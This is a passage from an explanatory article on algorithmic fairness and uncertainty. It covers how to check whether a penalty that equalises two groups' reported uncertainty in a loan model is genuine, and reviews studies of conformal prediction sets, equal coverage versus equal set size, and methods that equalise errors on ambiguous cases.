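| Log loss | 2.224 | 2.236 | 2.117 |
| Coverage, 95% intervals for single repayments | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| Coverage, 95% intervals for an occupation's average | 95% | 30% | 95% |
| Reported epistemic variance after halving A's records | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Noise estimate after adding errors with a variance of 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

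For both teams, group A became more certain and group B didn't change, so looking at which group moved doesn't distinguish them. Retraining distinguishes them clearly. The ratio is 19 instead of 25 because resampling only four people understates the variance by a quarter. For an amount, log loss is minus the logarithm of the height of the model's bell curve at the true value. It rises with the penalty and falls with the extra records. A sweep of λ would show log loss rising gradually, with values of 2.227 when the reported variance is 0.5 and 2.232 when it is 0.2.

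Coverage of the intervals for single repayments drops by only three points, because most of their width comes from noise. The intervals for an occupation's average don't include noise, and their coverage falls to 30%. Both teams pass the noise test, which adds random errors to the recorded amounts because there are no yes/no labels to flip. The test can't detect this penalty because the penalty acted only on the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

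The fault in the penalised model would have been harder to detect if training had also raised the model's noise estimate from 4 to 4.96. The total would then have stayed at 5, and the log loss and the coverage of single repayments would have matched the original model's. The developer would have had to rely on retraining, the occupation averages and the halving test.

Other combinations of results point to other explanations:

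| What moved | Gap after retraining | Held-out results | Halving the group's records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less certain group became surer | Closed | Its log loss fell and coverage held | Uncertainty rises | Real reduction |
| Less certain group became surer | Still open | Log loss no better, coverage of averages fell | No rise | Moved number |
| Less certain group became surer, but its noise estimate rose | Still open | Log loss unchanged | No rise | Lack of knowledge relabelled as noise |
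| Less certain group became surer | Narrower but open | Its log loss fell, coverage slightly low | Smaller rise than without the penalty | Partly real, partly moved |
| Less certain group became surer | Closed | Its log loss rose, with errors mostly in one direction | Small rise | Bias has replaced variance |
| More certain group became less sure | Little change | Its log loss rose | Either | Worse predictions or exaggerated uncertainty for that group |
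| More certain group became less sure | Either | Its log loss fell | Uncertainty rises | Overconfidence corrected |
| Either group | Either | Mixed | No rise, even without the penalty | Estimator doesn't follow the data, so halving can't test the penalty |

### Where the checks fail

Small groups are hard to test for much the same reason that they are hard to learn about. Suppose that a developer has 60 test cases from a group and the model's intervals contain the truth in 57 of them. The observed coverage is 95%, with a margin of error of

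1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/60) = 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. That range runs past 100%, and an exact calculation gives 86% to 99%.

In the invented example, the penalised model's true coverage for single repayments is 92%, so checking 60 borrowers individually will rarely reveal the problem. If the developer treats seven or more misses as a warning, a well-calibrated model triggers it 3% of the time and the penalised model only 19% of the time. Comparing averages by occupation makes better use of the same 60 borrowers. With 12 in each occupation, the difference between the actual and predicted average repayment has a variance of 1 + 4/12 = 1.33, but the penalised model implies only 0.04 + 4/12 = 0.37. A chi-square test on the five differences, with a 5% false alarm rate, would detect this mismatch about two-thirds of the time.

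Wrong labels are harder to detect, because held-out cases usually come from the same records as the training data. In the earlier example where half of a group's defaults go unrecorded, the test data has the same understated default rate as the training data, so calibration looks perfect. Flipping more labels shows only that the model reacts to errors the developer added. Finding the missing defaults requires another source, such as the lenders' own accounts.

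A check stops being independent evidence once it has influenced training. De Jong and colleagues combine their data and noise tests into one score, and show that a developer can improve it by adjusting the dropout rate. A developer can use that score to choose a method, but then needs a different test to evaluate the method. Retraining on resampled data also stops being an independent check if the developer puts its result in the loss, because heavy regularisation can make the retrained models agree on a wrong prediction. Test-set results have the same problem if the developer uses them to choose λ. At least one estimator and one set of cases should be kept out of all these decisions until the model is final.

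## When is equal reported uncertainty worth having anyway?

Even if the checks show that a penalty has changed only the reported figures, and the bank knows no more about either group than before, the change can still affect borrowers because staff and software act on those figures. Suppose the bank sends every applicant with a reported variance above 0.20 to a manual review that takes three weeks. For the groups with repayment rates of 0.7 and 0.9, ordinary training gives variances of 0.21 and 0.09, so only the first group waits. When the penalty closes the gap, both variances are 0.16 and nobody waits.

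That is an improvement if the review only takes up time, because the penalty has removed a burden that fell on one group. But the reviewer might learn each applicant's type of job, which made repayment easier to predict in the earlier example. The first group would then lose the chance of a decision based on better information.

### Prediction sets

The most direct evidence on how reported uncertainty affects decisions comes from prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of plausible answers that a model gives instead of a single answer, and a longer list signals more uncertainty. In conformal prediction, a common way to build these sets, the developer takes held-out cases with known answers and scores how badly the true answer fits each case, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer. The developer then finds the threshold that 90% of these scores fall at or below.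 For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below that threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included in the set. A photograph with probabilities of 0.6 for "singer", 0.3 for "guitarist" and 0.1 for "speaker" therefore gets a set containing "singer" and "guitarist". As long as new cases resemble the held-out ones, the sets contain the correct answer about 90% of the time.

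That coverage is an average over everyone, and it could be 95% in one group and 85% in another. Equal coverage means the sets contain the truth equally often in every group, which a developer can achieve with a separate threshold for each. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020) made the original case for equal coverage in *With Malice Towards None*. They argued that fair use of a recommendation system requires communicating its uncertainty to decision makers, and that its intervals should have equal coverage across protected groups. Equal set size means the average number of answers is the same in every group. This is the closest counterpart to a closed uncertainty gap, because the length of the list is the uncertainty a user sees.

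Equal reported uncertainty usually conflicts with equal coverage. If one group is harder to predict, equal coverage requires longer lists for that group and shorter ones for the other. Very small groups get the longest lists. For 90% coverage with n held-out cases from a group, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1) rounded up. For a group with eight cases, k is nine, but there are only eight scores, so its lists have to include every possible answer.

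### An experiment with 600 people

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how prediction sets affect people's decisions. They recruited 200 participants for each of three tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second (20 options), naming an occupation from a short biography (10 options), and naming the emotion in an actor's voice (8 options). They grouped the people in the photographs by apparent age, and the people in the biographies and recordings by sex.

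In each task, 50 participants worked without help, and another 50 saw prediction sets from each of three methods. All three methods aimed for 90% overall coverage. One used a shared conformal threshold, and another used separate thresholds for equal coverage. The third, the average-size method, used a single probability cut-off that gave sets of a chosen average length across all cases. Every participant answered 50 scored questions, for 30,000 answers in total.

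The researchers measured the benefit of the sets as an odds ratio. If people get 80% of questions right without help, their odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.37 raises that to 5.48 to 1, or 84.6% correct. To measure disparate impact, they divided the odds ratio of the group that benefited most by that of the group that benefited least, so a result of 1 means the groups benefited equally.

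| Task | Method | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Shared threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-size | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Shared threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average-size | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Shared threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
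| | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average-size | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, equal coverage made the benefit less equal than the shared threshold did. With photographs, it raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for people who looked under 25 and lowered them by 9% for people who looked over 65, although the second figure could be due to chance. With voices, the shared threshold gave odds ratios of 1.34 for women and 1.36 for men, while equal coverage gave 1.43 and 1.12. This is probably because people benefit most from short lists, especially lists of one, and equal coverage lengthens the lists for the group on which the model already does worse.

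Cresswell and colleagues recommend equal set size instead, because the benefit tended to be more equal where set sizes were similar. The evidence for this is weaker because none of their methods deliberately equalised set size between groups. The recommendation rests on a correlation across nine combinations of task and method. One clear exception is in the biographies, where the average-size sets differed in size by only 0.01 answers between the sexes, yet the ratio of benefits was as high as with equal coverage. The result about equal coverage is firmer because the researchers registered that hypothesis in advance, though they report no significance test for the ratios.

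### The same question with language models

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the participants with language models, which let them compare five methods and add a task, predicting income brackets from census data. One of the methods limits the length of each set and raises the limit until coverage reaches 90%. With this method, average lengths differed between groups by at most about 0.05 answers, so the results test equal set size, which the human experiment did not. The table shows how far the ratio of benefits exceeded 1, so 26% means a ratio of 1.26.

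| Task | Shared threshold | Equal coverage | Nearly equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 9.0% | 37.7% | 8.5% |
| Biographies | 6.9% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Voices | 10.5% | 79.2% | 17.0% |
| Income | 19.4% | 17.5% | 19.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that equal set size is associated with fairer results. Across their five methods, a larger gap in set size was correlated with a more unequal benefit in every task, but the correlation for income was only 0.03. Nearly equal sizes did clearly better than the shared threshold only on the biographies, and some of that advantage was due to chance. Averaged over 1,000 resamples of the results, the figures for the biographies were 6.5% with nearly equal sizes and 9.0% with the shared threshold.

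The language models are also not fully independent confirmation of the human result. When the researchers analysed the biographies with the statistical model from the human experiment, they got the opposite order, 27.4% for the shared threshold and 9.9% for equal coverage. After they adjusted for how often the language model chose an answer from the set, the order matched the human result.

The raw accuracies need no such adjustment, and they are evidence against equal coverage in two tasks. The accuracy gap between women's and men's voices was 1 point with the shared threshold and 12 points with equal coverage, and the largest gap between age groups in the photographs rose from 16 points to 22. For income, separate thresholds cut the accuracy gap from 3.2 points to 1.6, but they didn't make coverage any more equal. So there is good evidence that equal coverage can harm the group that is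 harder to predict, but much less evidence that enforcing equal set size helps.

### Levelling down

A developer can also equalise set sizes by making everyone's sets less useful. Critics of equality as an aim call this levelling down, meaning that inequality shrinks because some people become worse off and nobody better off. On the biographies, the shared threshold produced a single answer about 60% of the time for both sexes, while the nearly equal sets never contained just one answer. For all 13 groups in the four tasks, the language models were less accurate with the nearly equal sets than with the shared threshold. For example, accuracy on photographs of older people fell from 69.5% to 66.1%.

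An uncertainty-gap penalty can do the same, as when it raised the reported variance of the group with a 90% repayment rate from 0.09 to 0.16. But the objection is weaker when people compete for something. If the bank gives its 50 manual review places to the applicants with the most uncertain predictions, making one group's predictions vaguer gives that group more places and the other group fewer. The first group gains if the review is useful, and the other gains if it is only a burden.

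Nor does a smaller gap always require levelling down. Liu and colleagues also sorted the possible answers into clusters of similar difficulty and gave each cluster its own threshold, the same for every demographic group. On the photographs, this halved the gap in set size compared with the shared threshold and raised accuracy for all four age groups. (The ratio of benefits still got slightly worse, from 9.0% to 13.5% above 1.)

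### What equal reports can hide

Equal reports can conceal a difference that the person bearing the risk may need to know about. Suppose a clinic has treated 20 patients from a small group and 12 of them recovered. As with the 12 borrowers who repaid, the 95% interval for the recovery rate is 0.38 to 0.78 when calculated from these results, and 0.55 to 0.63 after rescaling. A patient who would refuse a treatment that might fail more often than it works has a reason to ask for more evidence if shown the first interval, but not if shown the second.

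Prediction sets of similar size can mislead in the same way if they all come with the same guarantee. In the photograph task, the sets were nearly equal in size but contained the right answer for 95% of younger people and 86% of older people. A user who sees "90%" beside every set will trust the sets for older people too much.

Equal group averages can also hide differences within the groups. Suppose that 80% of the women and 70% of the men in a dataset are teachers, and the rest are surgeons. The average set sizes might be:

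| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Surgeons | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Everyone | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Women get longer lists than men in both occupations, but the overall averages match because more of the women are in the easier one. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many such disagreements between overall and detailed comparisons in real data. Most of the larger ones disappeared when they reweighted the groups to have similar profiles.

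Equal coverage has the same weakness. On biographies, Gao and colleagues gave women and men equal coverage overall, but in the worst occupation the two sexes' coverage still differed by 16 percentage points. Adjusting the scores by sex within each occupation cut the gap to 9 points and kept the coverage guarantee for each sex. This improvement is limited because a group's overall coverage is the average over its occupations. If that average stays fixed, raising coverage for women in one occupation means lowering it for women in at least one other.

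### Equalising only the errors that come from lack of knowledge

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose equalising errors rather than reported uncertainty, and only the errors that come from lack of knowledge. No model can avoid the errors that come from noise, so equalising those means deliberately making wrong decisions about people whose cases are clear. Where equally accurate models disagree, however, the choice between them is arbitrary, and the developer can choose in a way that treats the groups equally.

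The method finds ambiguous cases by training many classifiers that are almost as accurate as the best one. A case is ambiguous if any two of them disagree about it. The method then picks a classifier at random for each decision, with probabilities that equalise the groups' error rates on the ambiguous cases. In the paper's example, two classifiers are both 80% accurate. The groups' false positive rates differ by 32 percentage points with the first and by 25 points in the opposite direction with the second. Using the first for 44% of decisions and the second for 56% makes the differences cancel on average. A conventional fairness method that also tries to equalise the errors due to noise is 68% accurate on the same data.

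On COMPAS, Ali and colleagues' method reduced the differences between Black and white defendants on ambiguous cases to 1 point for false positive rates and 3 points for false negative rates, with no loss of accuracy. Over all cases, the false positive rate was still 14 points higher for Black defendants. They accept a remaining gap like this because they attribute it to noise.

The main difficulty is telling the two kinds of error apart. One of Ali and colleagues' search methods classed 12% of COMPAS cases as ambiguous, and the other classed 50%. On artificial data, allowing classifiers to be 9 points less accurate than the best instead of 3 raised the ambiguous share from 26% to 51%. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous cases can also contain noise. They assume that the classifiers are flexible enough to fit the true pattern. If they aren't, all of them may make the same mistake,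 and it will be misclassified as noise. The main experiments used linear classifiers, for which that assumption is doubtful.

Even a perfect separation would leave a problem, because what counts as noise depends on what the bank has recorded. Models trained on thin credit files like those Blattner and Nelson studied might all agree. The method would then count their errors as noise and ignore them, although a lender could reduce those errors by collecting fuller records.

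This approach also gives a reason not to penalise the epistemic gap. If the penalty makes the models agree about the less certain group, fewer of that group's cases will look ambiguous, and applicants whom a randomly chosen classifier might have approved could lose that chance.

### When each side is right

The case for equal reports is strongest when high reported uncertainty triggers a burden and the extra scrutiny rarely changes the decision. For example, a bank that asks one group for more documents because it has few records on that group is hard to defend if the documents make no difference. If the report directs something useful, such as a doctor's attention, it should follow the underlying uncertainty. When people use a model's list of possible answers as advice, similar list lengths across groups are a sensible aim, but the developer should measure whether people in each group make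 better decisions.

Equal reports also need to stay calibrated within each group, which the group-by-group checks on held-out data can test. Equal reports can be accurate if the two groups' outcomes are equally predictable, but not if the groups have repayment rates of 0.7 and 0.9. In that case the bank can keep the probabilities and change how it uses them. For instance, it could review the most uncertain tenth of each group, where the law allows it to consider group membership. This would equalize review rates but not necessarily approval rates, since Rosenblatt and Witter found that abstaining on uncertain cases didn't reduce the imbalance in outcomes.

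The remaining condition is that someone tells the people affected what the equal figures leave out. A label on a prediction set could give the coverage for the relevant age group instead of the overall 90%. For the older people in the photographs, that would be about 86%, with a margin of error of 7 points because the test data included only 91 of them. A loan applicant who sees only the same margin of error as everyone else has no reason to offer more evidence of her income or ask for a review, but she could do either if she knew that the bank has just 20 records of people like her.
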